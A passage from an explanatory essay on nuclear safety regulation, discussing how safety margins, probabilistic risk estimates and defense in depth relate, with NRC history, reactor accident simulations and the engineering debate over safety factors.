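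The agency started a follow-up trial in June 2007, using the Zion plant in Illinois. The trial combined a 10 percent power increase with a change the NRC had proposed to its rules for loss-of-coolant accidents. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's web page on the project, *Task Group on Safety Margin Applications and Assessment (SM2A)*, participants defined the plant's starting conditions, chose accident sequences from event trees, and simulated those sequences with an analysis of uncertainty. They aimed to calculate how much more often the plant would exceed its safety limits. The agency's final report, *Safety Margin Evaluation* (2011), focused mainly on whether the method was feasible.

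### The American program

American researchers took up the idea because they expected plants to run much longer than their original licenses allowed. The Department of Energy, its Idaho National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, started a joint program called Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization. *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization* (Hess, Dinh and colleagues, 2009) explains that higher power can raise the load while aging lowers the capacity. Load and capacity may also become harder to predict after 60 or 80 years of operation.

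The 2009 paper still defines margin as the minimum distance between load and capacity, but adds that a margin matters only to the degree that it exceeds the uncertainty. By 2014, the program had replaced this distance with the probability that load will exceed capacity (Hess, *A Perspective on the Use of Risk Informed Safety Margin Characterization*).

*BWR Station Black Out* (Mandelli, Smith and colleagues, 2016) applies the approach to a blackout at a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam directly in the reactor vessel. In the scenario, the plant loses grid power and its diesel generators later fail. Steam-driven pumps keep the core covered with water for a while, but they need batteries for control, and their exhaust steam heats a large pool of water. If the pool gets too hot, operators have to release the pressure in the reactor, which stops the pumps from working. To protect the core,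 the crew must then restore power or connect the plant's fire-fighting water in time.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at the reactor's normal power and 10,000 at 120 percent. Each run used random values for factors such as when the generators failed, how long repairs and batteries lasted, and how quickly the crew connected the water. They counted the core as damaged if the cladding reached its failure temperature before help arrived. The load here is largely the time the crew needs, and the capacity is largely the time the cladding takes to reach that temperature.

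The scenario led to core damage with a probability of 0.98 percent at normal power and 1.96 percent at 120 percent power. The higher power also cut the time available to restore electricity by about an hour on average. When the blackout began one hour after the loss of the grid, the pool reached its heat limit in 3.5 hours instead of 4.5.

The team then added portable generators, which American plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident, to its analysis of the uprated plant. The probability of core damage fell to 0.46 percent, less than half its value before the power increase. Judged by probability alone, the generators more than restored the lost margin. But the researchers had assumed that crews would restore power in 15 minutes on average, a figure from a simple table that converts task difficulty into minutes. The repair times it replaced averaged over seven hours. The researchers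 noted that the assumption might not match any real plant. If it is too optimistic, much of the improvement disappears. Whether or not it is, the crew has about an hour less to act at the higher power.

Their treatment of the cladding shows how a probabilistic calculation can eliminate the regulator's share of the margin. They drew the failure temperature from a triangular distribution running from 1,800°F to 2,600°F and peaking at 2,200°F, the regulatory limit. Half of the simulated failure temperatures were therefore below the limit. Under this distribution, cladding at 2,170°F would meet the regulation and still fail about 43 percent of the time. The Nuclear Energy Agency's group had assumed that failure below the limit was negligible. The distribution may well be too pessimistic, since its lower end is a PRA threshold, not a measured failure point, but either way the limit no longer has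 any special role in the calculation.

Repeating a simulation at higher power can also reveal dangers that a single calculation would miss. Hess describes a study of a different type of reactor in which the steam generators lose their normal water supply. In most cases the probability of core damage rose only slightly as the power increased. But with one combination of working equipment, it was negligible at 110 percent power and substantial at 115 percent, which Hess describes as a possible "cliff edge". With that equipment, a plant at 110 percent would have a negligible probability of core damage but very little margin.

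### Can one probability check another?

If a margin is itself a probability, the NRC's margin test may only repeat its risk test.

Exceedance frequency is largely not independent of probabilistic risk targets. When the safety limit concerns the core, the total exceedance frequency is a core damage frequency calculated in finer detail, so it can't provide a separate check on that figure. The slower diesel generators that let the fuel reach 2,230°F fail the deterministic test, but the accident is so rare that they would easily pass a test based on exceedance frequency.

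The probability that the load exceeds the limit in a given accident can be a more useful check on its own than when multiplied by the accident's frequency. A regulator could require the load to stay below the limit with 95 percent probability in every listed accident, however rare. Engineers using the 59-run method already aim for this standard. Under such a rule, the owner of the slower diesels could not pass by showing that the accident almost never happens, and the protection would remain even if the estimate of how often pipes break were badly wrong.

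This test is independent of the accident's frequency, but not of the model that predicts the load. If that model leaves out a source of heat, the calculated probability of exceeding the limit will be too low, and so will the core damage frequency. The distance to the limit in degrees comes from the same model, so it will be off by as much as the predicted temperature is. But a reviewer can see from that distance how large an error the design could absorb. In the earlier example, it would take an error of 200 units for Design A and 400 for Design B to bring the average load up to the average capacity, however uncertain the analysts think their estimates are.

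The distance from limit to failure is even more independent, because regulators can base the limit on tests of the material without using the plant's accident model. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's method keeps this protection by counting any load above the limit as a failure. But the group also suggested that some limits, such as the design pressure of a containment, might be too strict for risk calculations and could be set differently there. Each such revision would make the estimate more realistic but remove some of the independent protection.

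The American program doesn't rely on the probability alone either. Hess sets out an eight-step process for managing margins, one of which deals with "uncharacterized risk", meaning whatever the models leave out. Hess's advice for that step is to understand the limits of the analysis and add "good engineering practices" as needed. A required minimum distance would be one such practice, and a minimum of 300 units would reject Design A and accept Design B. The regulator would still have to justify the 300. The model's own standard deviation is a poor guide, as the Kori results suggest, because it covers only the uncertainties that the analysts included. A better starting point would be the record of how far similar models' predictions have differed from experimental results.

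## Is defense in depth a basic requirement or a remedy for uncertainty?

Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats safety margins and defense in depth as separate principles. Margin is the spare strength in a single layer of protection. Defense in depth concerns how many layers a plant has and whether one cause can defeat several of them at once.

Suppose two plants each need one emergency pump to run after an accident, in a room that analysts expect to reach 120°F. Plant A has a single pump that works up to 200°F. Plant B has three pumps that work up to 122°F, any one of which is enough. Plant A has plenty of margin but no depth, because nothing replaces its pump if a bearing seizes. Plant B can lose two pumps to seized bearings and still cool the core. But its pumps share the same thin margin, so if the room gets five degrees hotter than expected, all three fail together and provide no more protection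 than a single layer would.

Early regulators distinguished defense in depth from safety margins. In 1967 Clifford Beck, a senior official at the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that designers used defense in depth and also "extra margins of safety at key points", according to the NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*. Later usage is looser. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) reviewed six decades of documents and found two definitions that count margins as part of defense in depth.

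### Structuralists and rationalists

By the late 1990s, specialists disagreed about why a plant should have several layers of protection. The ACRS named the two positions in its 1999 letter on defense in depth. Three committee members and a co-author developed them in the attached paper.

A *structuralist* keeps asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" The cooling might fail, so the plant needs backup cooling. The backup might fail too, so the plant needs a containment, and the containment might leak, so it needs an emergency plan for evacuation. The regulations record the results. Under this view, a plant must have a containment and an emergency plan however unlikely it is to need them.

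A *rationalist* adds layers to make up for weaknesses in the risk analysis. The regulator first sets numerical targets, and analysts use a PRA to show that the plant meets them. They then look at the uncertainties, especially those from what the model leaves out, and decide what extra protection would compensate for them. They use engineering judgment only after taking the analysis as far as they can.

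The two views often lead to the same plant design. They diverge as knowledge improves, because a rationalist expects to need fewer layers of defense when there is less uncertainty. The ACRS and its sister committee on nuclear waste applied this rationalist reasoning to industrial and medical uses of radioactive material in a joint letter, the NRC's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (2000). Many of these uses have a long enough record for analysts to estimate the risk from data, so the committees thought defense in depth could be "minimal" there, though a structuralist would still want to know what happens if the shielding fails.

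The Commission's 1999 definition of "risk-informed" left open whether a good enough PRA could one day justify a decision by itself. A rationalist would say that it could, at least in principle, but a structuralist would disagree. They would also disagree about margins, because a rationalist would let the required distance from a limit shrink as the calculation improved.

Drouin and colleagues found that regulators took a purely structuralist approach for roughly the first 30 years. In a 1957 report on possible reactor accidents, the government said it would require "multiple lines of defense" before licensing a power reactor. Regulators had no PRA, so they could hardly have based the number of layers on an estimate of uncertainty.

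### The complaint about arbitrary appeals

The ACRS wrote its letter because it had seen "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" block or delay changes that risk analysis supported. It gave four examples:

- Regulators were reluctant to set new, risk-informed limits on leaks from steam generator tubes, because the tubes are one of the barriers.
- They delayed applying the approach of Regulatory Guide 1.174 to section 50.59, the rule on changes that owners make without NRC approval.
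- They were too cautious about matching quality controls to the importance of the equipment.
- They delayed requirements for software-based control systems.

The NRC proposed a risk-informed version of section 50.59 in July 2026, 27 years later. The paper also notes that regulators responded more vigorously when a PRA exposed a safety gap than when it showed that a rule or system added little.

The committee had a point, since a regulator who can always ask "what if this fails?" has no obvious place to stop. But the committee did not argue the four cases in detail, and the first is less arbitrary than it sounds. Steam generator tubes separate radioactive coolant from steam that leaves the containment, so a leaking tube can let radioactive material bypass the containment.

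The ACRS wanted regulators to show, as quantitatively as possible, that each measure was necessary and sufficient. To apply this test, regulators need a standard. A measure is necessary if the plant would not meet the standard without it, and measures are sufficient if the plant needs no others to meet it. Targets for CDF and LERF already existed, and the committee called for a further limit on the uncertainty in each estimate. The Commission would set this limit as a matter of policy, much as it had set its safety goals.

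### How a limit on uncertainty would work

The committee illustrated the proposal with a plant that has a CDF of one in 10,000 per year and a containment that fails in half of all core damage accidents. An NRC study of five plants had indicated that such a containment was generally good enough to meet the safety goal for early deaths, for which a LERF of one in 100,000 per year is a proxy. The containment would fail about once in 20,000 years, but not all of those failures would count toward LERF.

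The ACRS asked whether this containment provided enough defense in depth, and answered that the plant must pass three tests, on CDF, LERF and the uncertainty in LERF. If the uncertainty is too great, the owner has to add protection, perhaps with a better containment, or reduce LERF until the uncertainty becomes acceptable. The committee suggested tolerating more uncertainty when LERF is further below its limit.

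Suppose the Commission required analysts to be 95 percent confident that LERF was below 0.00002 per year. They calculate an average of 0.000008, which meets the ordinary limit of 0.00001, but their upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 0.000024, so the plant fails the new requirement. If the owner improves the containment so that it fails half as often, the two figures drop to 0.000004 and 0.000012, and the plant passes. The regulator can therefore justify asking for the better containment, and can justify stopping there because the plant then meets both limits.

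As with the Kori margins, the stated uncertainty covers only what the analysts included. If they had left out earthquakes, the 95 percent figure might have been 0.000018, and the plant would have passed with its original containment even though the model would have been less complete.

The committee recognized that a PRA does not capture every uncertainty. It suggested limiting only the uncertainties that a PRA can quantify, and setting those limits low enough to leave room for the others. But nobody can calculate how much room to leave for failures that no one has thought of, so these limits would need their own safety margin, which someone would have to choose by judgment.

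### Fire and smoke

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed requiring defense in depth against particular hazards that probabilistic risk assessment handles poorly, and gave fire as an example. A fire is most dangerous where the cables for a system and its backup run close together. Analysts estimate how often damaging fires start in these places by multiplying the observed frequency of fires by two fractions that are largely guesses: the share of fires large enough to do damage, and the share of those that start in the critical places.

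Say a plant has one fire every ten years, 5 percent of fires are large enough, and 2 percent of those are in a critical place:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001 per year

If both fractions should be three times higher, the true figure is nine times higher, or 0.0009. With an estimate this uncertain, the committee thought it reasonable to impose strict controls and regular inspections in the critical places. Because the models left out smoke, the committee also thought the regulator might require protection for sensitive equipment and barriers to stop smoke from spreading.

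Analysts could not calculate how much these measures would reduce the risk, so the ACRS accepted that the regulator would have to prescribe which ones were necessary and how much was enough. That is close to the practice the ACRS had complained about. One improvement is that the regulator must identify a specific weakness in the model, so an owner who fixes it can ask for the requirement to be relaxed.

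This works only for weaknesses that someone has noticed. Before anyone worried about smoke, a rationalist would have had no particular reason to ask for a smoke barrier. A structuralist who asked what would happen if a room full of equipment were lost might have put the backup equipment in another room, gaining some protection against smoke without thinking of it.

### The compromise

The paper described two options. The NRC could make defense in depth a supplement to risk analysis at every level, but that would reverse the Commission's 1995 policy, under which PRA supports defense in depth. The preferred option, for the time being, was to be structuralist at the top level and rationalist below it.

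At the top level, the regulator would set separate goals for different stages of an accident, such as one for CDF and another for the probability that the containment fails once the core is damaged. The joint letter of 2000 cites figures that the NRC had already used in this way: a CDF of one in 10,000 and a containment failure probability of one in ten. Together they give the LERF limit of one in 100,000. If LERF were the only target, an owner could meet it by making core damage ten times rarer and building no containment. Separate goals would require a containment even if the cooling system were very reliable.

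Separate goals also reduce the regulator's dependence on the weakest part of the analysis. Uncertainty grows as analysts move from the event that starts an accident to the harm to the public, so the final risk figure is the least certain. The regulator could add goals for a lower level, such as how often safety systems may be unavailable. The authors considered how far down to set goals to be a policy question. Below the lowest level with goals, the regulator would ask for extra protection only where the PRA was uncertain or left something out.

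They expected this arrangement to be temporary. They wrote that the rationalist view would "ultimately" provide the strongest foundation, once PRA could adequately treat most of the phenomena of interest, but they did not explain how anyone would know when it could. In the joint letter, written a year later, the committees were more cautious about the models. They said that "what if we are wrong?", the question structuralists ask about a pump or a wall, was still a valid question to ask of a PRA.

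### What the NRC did with the proposal

The NRC did not formally choose between the two views. According to Drouin and colleagues, a 2007 staff report on licensing future reactors combined them by using defense-in-depth principles alongside probabilistic criteria for judging whether a plant had enough defense in depth. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, an NRC task force recommended a new framework that balanced defense in depth with risk. In 2013 the staff responded by proposing a Commission policy statement to define defense in depth, with guidance on deciding what was adequate.

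George Apostolakis, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, was by then a commissioner. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) shows that he saw merit in a policy statement but wanted to wait for a broader decision about risk management. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki opposed the idea because she saw no clear need for it and thought the agency benefited from the flexibility of not having "one rote and regimented approach". But she liked the history of defense in depth that the staff had attached to the proposal and asked for it to be republished, which led to the 2016 review.

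In *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (2015), the NRC staff gave up on a definition and criteria for defense in depth and chose to improve the wording of Regulatory Guide 1.174 instead. They estimated that developing the definition and criteria would take 6.3 staff-years for reactors alone, with uncertain benefits. All three members of the public who commented on the issue wanted criteria, although two wanted them only if they integrated defense in depth with risk information. The agency's lawyers said that criteria would make decisions more consistent and easier to defend in court. Mary Drouin, the lead author of the 2016 review, formally dissented and estimated that the work would take no more than 1.5 staff-years for the whole agency.

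In their review, Drouin and colleagues found proposals for two to five layers of defense. Most of the documents gave no criteria for how much defense in depth was enough, and the few that did relied mainly on risk. There was much more agreement that its purpose was to compensate for uncertainty.

The NRC therefore tends to justify defense in depth as a rationalist would, while requiring much of what a structuralist would. A regulator can believe that layers matter because of uncertainty and still make some of them mandatory, since the most worrying uncertainty is about unforeseen failures, and no one can measure that uncertainty for a particular plant. Using risk criteria to decide whether a plant has enough layers is harder to defend, because the layers then no longer provide an independent check on the risk estimate.

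The review's example of an unforeseen failure is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed, the operators made things worse, and part of the core melted. The containment prevented a significant release of radioactive material even though nobody had anticipated that sequence of events. We cannot infer from a single accident how often a containment will help.

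### A reactor that meets its target without a containment

The ACRS acknowledged that if the NRC were rationalist even at the top level, a plant could conceivably meet its LERF goal without a containment. For example, a new reactor with no containment might have an estimated CDF of 0.000005 per year. Even if every core damage accident caused a large early release, its LERF would be 0.000005 per year, half the limit.

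A structuralist would reject the design because nothing would hold back the radioactive material if the core were damaged, but a rationalist would approve it if the uncertainty in the analysis was low enough.

Suppose the analysts missed something and the true CDF is 0.0001, twenty times their estimate. Without a containment, LERF is also 0.0001, ten times the limit. A containment that holds in nine accidents out of ten would reduce LERF to 0.00001, which is the limit. That is a strong argument for requiring a containment even though the original estimate was acceptable.

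The argument assumes that whatever damages the core leaves the containment intact. In a 2002 paper that Drouin and colleagues summarize, Karl Fleming and Fred Silady warned that containments are rarely independent barriers. If the missing accident were an earthquake that also broke the containment half the time, LERF would be 0.00005, still five times the limit. Structuralists can overestimate a layer's value if they count it without checking what it shares with the other layers.

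A rationalist might also want a containment because LERF is too narrow a target. It leaves out releases slow enough for people nearby to escape, though these can still make land unusable. In 1999 the ACRS asked for additional criteria covering environmental contamination, workers' health and total deaths, and a reactor without a containment might fail some of them.

The NRC has faced a version of this choice with reactors that do not use water as a coolant. The NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background* explains that a broken pipe in a large water-cooled reactor can release very hot water under high pressure, and the containment has to retain radioactive material afterward. Developers of other designs wanted to use something other than this kind of containment. One such design was the pebble-bed reactor, which is cooled by helium and fueled with tiny coated grains. Nuclear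 Engineering International's *PBMR containment or confinement* reported that antinuclear groups insisted on a traditional leak-tight containment for it. Dana Powers, who had signed the 1999 letter as ACRS chairman, thought the real issue was whether the proposed building would limit the effects of an accident as much as defense in depth required.

NRC staff moved toward a similar position. In 2003 they recommended judging a building by how well it performed, whether or not it could hold pressure (Federal Register, 2003). The Commission asked for more work. In the NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018), the staff proposed a method for setting the performance criteria. Under this approach a design needs a "functional containment", which Hogan Lovells' *NRC Issues Paper to Commission on “Functional Containment” Concept* describes as one or more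 barriers that together do enough to keep radioactive material from escaping. The question had been open for more than 25 years, according to GAIN, a government program that supports reactor developers, and the NRC now lists it among its *Resolved Policy Issues*.

This outcome resembles the 1999 compromise. Every design must have some way of holding in radioactive material, but the developer can use analysis to show that an unconventional one works. The same barrier may then count twice. In a pebble-bed reactor, the coating on each grain of fuel helps keep the fuel intact and also holds in radioactive material if other systems fail. If both protections depend almost entirely on the coating, a manufacturing fault could defeat them at once, much as the hot room disabled all three of Plant B's pumps. The NRC's 2026 rule for new reactors guards against this by barring designs that rely on a single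 feature.

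## Can a good risk estimate justify waiving a margin?

The reactor without a containment met its risk target, but only because its analysts had assumed that they had missed nothing. The case for making safety margins an independent requirement applies the same worry to every risk estimate. It has three premises:

1. Risk estimates leave out some failures and get others wrong.
2. Nobody can put a reliable number on how much these omissions and mistakes add to the risk.
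3. Margins protect against some of them.

If all three premises are true, an acceptable risk estimate isn't enough by itself to justify waiving a margin. This doesn't settle how large a margin should be or whether other evidence could justify a smaller one. Critics have disputed each premise, and also the step from the premises to a requirement, since a margin can protect people and still cost too much.

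### The chance that the argument is flawed

An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. If X is the disaster and A means that the expert's argument is sound, then

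P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10,000:

| | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 0.000000001 × 0.999 | about 0.000000001 |
| Argument flawed | 0.0001 × 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
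| Total | | about 0.0000001 |

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. In their own example, Ord and colleagues assumed a 1 in 1,000 probability of disaster if the argument was flawed, which brings the total to 1 in a million.

The formula also shows that when an estimate is already very low, a margin can reduce the total risk far more than lowering the estimate further. If the analysts improved the design until their model gave 1 in a trillion, the total would fall by only 1 percent. Checks that halved the chance of a flaw would cut the total almost in half. A margin that made disaster ten times less likely in the event of a flaw would cut the total by about 90 percent.

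Some estimates are so low that they give almost no information about the real risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning, so any real danger comes almost entirely from the possibility that the physics is wrong.

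Reactor estimates are much less extreme, and the formula matters less for them. Suppose a plant has an estimated CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year, and there is a 10 percent chance that the analysts made a mistake that hides a tenfold higher risk. The corrected CDF is 1.9 in 100,000, which is nearly double the original estimate but still well below 1 in 10,000.

The correction can be much larger for a proposed change to a plant, because the calculated increase in risk may be tiny. The slower diesel generators added only 1 in 10 million to CDF, since the analysts assumed that the grid would fail in one pipe break out of a hundred. But an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe might well bring down the grid too. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the analysts were wrong about this and that the two failures always happen together. The increase would then be 1 in 100,000, and the corrected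 figure is

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.00000109

This is eleven times the original estimate and just over the NRC's threshold for a very small increase. With the old start time, the calculated fuel temperature was 1,900°F, so the fuel would survive this accident whether it happened once in 10 million years or once in 100,000 years. The margin therefore protects against an error in the estimated frequency, but not against an equally serious error in the calculated temperature.

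### How often careful people get it wrong

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high as too low. But when an estimate is 1 in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, and it could be much higher.

Error rates in other fields offer some evidence of how common serious flaws are in risk analyses. One study of biomedical papers found that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures come from reactor analyses, and a rounding error rarely changes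 a conclusion, so they are a very rough guide.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might create a kind of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Their analysis took about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk they calculated. At the same rate, a PRA with 3,000 inputs would have a 26 percent chance of at least one error. Most of these errors would hardly affect CDF, but overlooking something like the shared bad fuel could make the estimate several times too low.

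The collider argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that planets and stars have survived similar collisions with cosmic rays, but people can only live on a planet that has survived, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw and found an even lower upper limit on the risk, 1 in a trillion per year. Because an argument can be flawed without hiding a serious risk, as this one was, the formula needs a separate figure for the probability of disaster when there is a flaw.

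### Can anyone price what the estimate leaves out?

The formula can also support the opposite conclusion, that a separate margin test is unnecessary. If regulators can estimate the chance of a flaw and its consequences, they can include both in the risk estimate and judge the plant by the corrected total.

But the probability of disaster given a flaw is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues say this of their own collider example, and add that no argument can fully allow for its own failure. That would take a second argument about the reliability of the first, and the second could be wrong too. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) doubts that an engineering calculation could accurately account for the possibility that it is mistaken. He also points out that engineers have no meaningful probabilities for how people will behave around a new machine.

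*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable in managing risk. Anyone who has to make a choice, even if they choose to do nothing, has only rough figures to work with. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats margins as a way to avoid guessing, because a regulator who requires 300 degrees of margin has guessed how large the errors might be.

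Rough figures can also be useful. Ord and colleagues used their formula to work backward from an acceptable risk for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even assuming the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below about 0.15 percent. They knew of no argument that justified a figure that low.

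In that case, rough guesses were enough to show that the safety report should not be treated as conclusive. They are less useful for deciding whether a change to a reactor meets a numerical limit. If the reviewers of the slower diesels had put the chance of a mistake at 1 percent instead of 10, which is just as defensible, the corrected increase would have been 2 in 10 million, well within the "very small" range. The premise that nobody can quantify the omissions is therefore too strong if it means that we know nothing about them, but nobody can quantify them as precisely as the risk guidelines require.

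Checking the estimate more thoroughly, which an owner might offer to do instead of keeping the margin, helps most when the checks are independent. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider against fears about black holes with three arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed. If each had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But two teams who model the same plant usually rely on the same failure data and industry standards, so they are likely to miss some of the same problems.

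### What a margin can absorb

Engineers often express a margin as a *safety factor*, the capacity divided by the load. A bridge with a factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads or weaker material than expected, errors in the theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can often describe the variation in loads and materials. The argument here concerns the other three, which are mistakes in the analysis or in how people apply it.

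How much a margin helps depends on the size of the mistake. Ord and colleagues describe a 1954 American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, in which the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb produced 15 megatons. A safety zone designed for twice the highest prediction would have been big enough. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin, who didn't know about radioactive heating, calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his higher figure, and no ordinary safety factor would have covered the error. Extra margin against one kind of load also doesn't prevent other failures, such as the seized pump bearing at Plant A.

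Many reliability engineers, who design structures to meet a target probability of failure, think safety factors are a poor tool even for the problems they do address. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an early statement of this view, argues for replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure, because strength and load both vary and so no single value of the factor means much. Elishakoff's NASA report *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (2001) collects more complaints. One engineer called the safety factor "a serious threat to real progress in design". Another thought it absurd to keep refining stress analysis and then compare the results with a limit based on dubious empirical numbers. Elishakoff suspects that the factors also serve as a kind of insurance for design companies.

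Elishakoff proposes to calculate the factor from the reliability that the engineer wants. If the load follows a bell curve and the strength is known exactly,

safety factor = 1 + v × z

where v is the standard deviation of the load divided by its mean, and z is the number of standard deviations needed for the chosen reliability. When v is 5 percent, one failure in a thousand requires a factor of about 1.15, and one in a million requires about 1.24. An engineer can use this method to give every way of failing the same reliability, whereas traditional factors may protect heavily against one and barely against another.

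The objection to this is that it is circular, because a factor calculated from the risk target depends on the same assumptions as the risk estimate and so can't be used to check them. With v still at 5 percent, a target of one failure in 100,000 requires a factor of 1.21 if the load follows a bell curve, but more than 1.4 if it follows a curve with the same mean and spread and a longer upper tail. An engineer who assumed the bell curve and built to 1.21 would get about one failure in 400 if the other curve were correct. Hansson notes that test data are often too sparse to tell such curves apart.

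Conservative figures chosen without a reliability target can make a design too strong or too weak without the designer knowing. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) examined designs based on an "A-basis value", a deliberately low figure for a material's strength that about 99 percent of samples should exceed. The resulting parts were stronger than necessary when the goal was 99 percent reliability, but when the goal was one failure in 10 million, their failure rate was orders of magnitude above the target. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) also warns that safety factors typically make designs overly conservative, and that badly chosen ones can make them unreliable. It recommends building caution into the probabilities instead, by accounting for how badly a design fails as well as how often.

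These are good reasons not to assume that a pessimistic number always makes a design safe. They are weaker reasons to abandon margins, because both works measure designs only against failures that the analyst has modeled, so neither can test how well a margin protects against failures that nobody has modeled.

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that it should not, because the two methods are good at different things. Probabilistic risk assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications it can't provide an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) had already proposed combining the two methods by pairing an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor"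 for incomplete knowledge. Even Elishakoff concludes that the methods don't contradict each other.

The remaining dispute is whether a margin should ever have a basis other than a reliability target. The reliability engineers have the better case when loads and materials vary in known ways, but they have no probability distribution from which to calculate a safety factor for unforeseen failures.

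### Probability comes back in

A regulator who asks for a "sufficient" margin has to decide how much is sufficient, which depends on how large the errors are likely to be. Critics conclude that the margin test is just a less explicit probability judgment.

The regulator needs a judgment about probability to set the requirement, but it can make that judgment once, for all plants, from the record of past prediction errors. This is different from letting each owner's estimate override the requirement. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as methods for making decisions, not definitions of what makes a decision right. On this view, a regulator can agree that the probability of harm is what ultimately matters and still require 300 degrees of margin, because the people applying the rule can't calculate that probability well enough.

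The margin is then only partly independent of probability. It doesn't depend on a particular owner's assumptions about earthquakes or diesel fuel, but it does depend on general evidence about errors, and that evidence could be wrong.

### What margins cost

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, money that could save many more people elsewhere. Hansson says a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and an error could be disastrous. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its builders trusted its watertight compartments.

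Most people will agree about the lifeboats, but the possibility of error doesn't justify every expense. In the worked example above, allowing for a flaw made the disaster about a hundred times more likely. That correction would lower the cost of the lifeboats to about $10 million per life saved, which a regulator might well accept. If the chance of a flaw were ten times smaller, the cost would be about $90 million, and the regulator might refuse. Hansson offers no rule for where to stop, and an engineer could use the same argument to defend a second set of lifeboats.

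Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging." If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, they might forbid almost anything. Ord and colleagues reply that although nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. The objection is weaker against margins that protect a particular barrier from a known kind of damage. But those margins still cost money, and a regulator has to compare that cost with something.

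Some critics think regulators should explicitly compare a margin with other uses of the money. A regulator who demands margins without making this comparison may leave people less safe. Jongejan (2008) notes in *How safe is safe enough?* that the Dutch government committed itself to managing risk because it could never rule out disasters completely, and that it regarded absolute safety as a false promise.

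Margins can also hinder better protection. The owner of the slower diesels argued that gentler starts would prevent more accidents than the delay would cause. *Contributions to risk management*, a thesis from the University of Stavanger, warns that analysts often judge safety measures one at a time, overlook effects that cancel the benefit, and can give caution too much or too little weight. As an example of such an effect, Hansson cites drivers who went faster or braked later when they had better brakes.

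But the claimed benefit is also an estimate. The owner expected each generator's failure rate to fall from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. A standard statistical calculation shows that detecting this difference reliably from failure counts would take about 300,000 starts at each failure rate. No plant will ever record that many starts, so the owner would need direct evidence of how fast starts wear out the engines.

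Pessimistic assumptions can also hide which risks matter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) listed caution among the main strengths of its traditional approach, but said the main weakness was that it could not measure how much each system or operator action mattered to risk. Suppose one accident happens once in 100,000 years and another once in a million, but the analyst's assumptions inflate the rarer accident's frequency fiftyfold. The rarer accident then appears five times as frequent as the other, and the owner may spend the safety budget on the wrong one.

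This is a strong argument against putting pessimism into the risk model, but a weak one against a separate margin test, because the owner can use a realistic model to rank the risks and still keep a required distance from each limit. The regulator then has to watch for safety that is lost when models improve. Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub (2021) studied "hidden safety", the extra caution that standard structural models may contain, such as those for wind loads in the European building code. When engineers switch to a more advanced model, they may need to adjust the explicit safety factors to compensate for losing that caution.

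### How independent should the requirement be?

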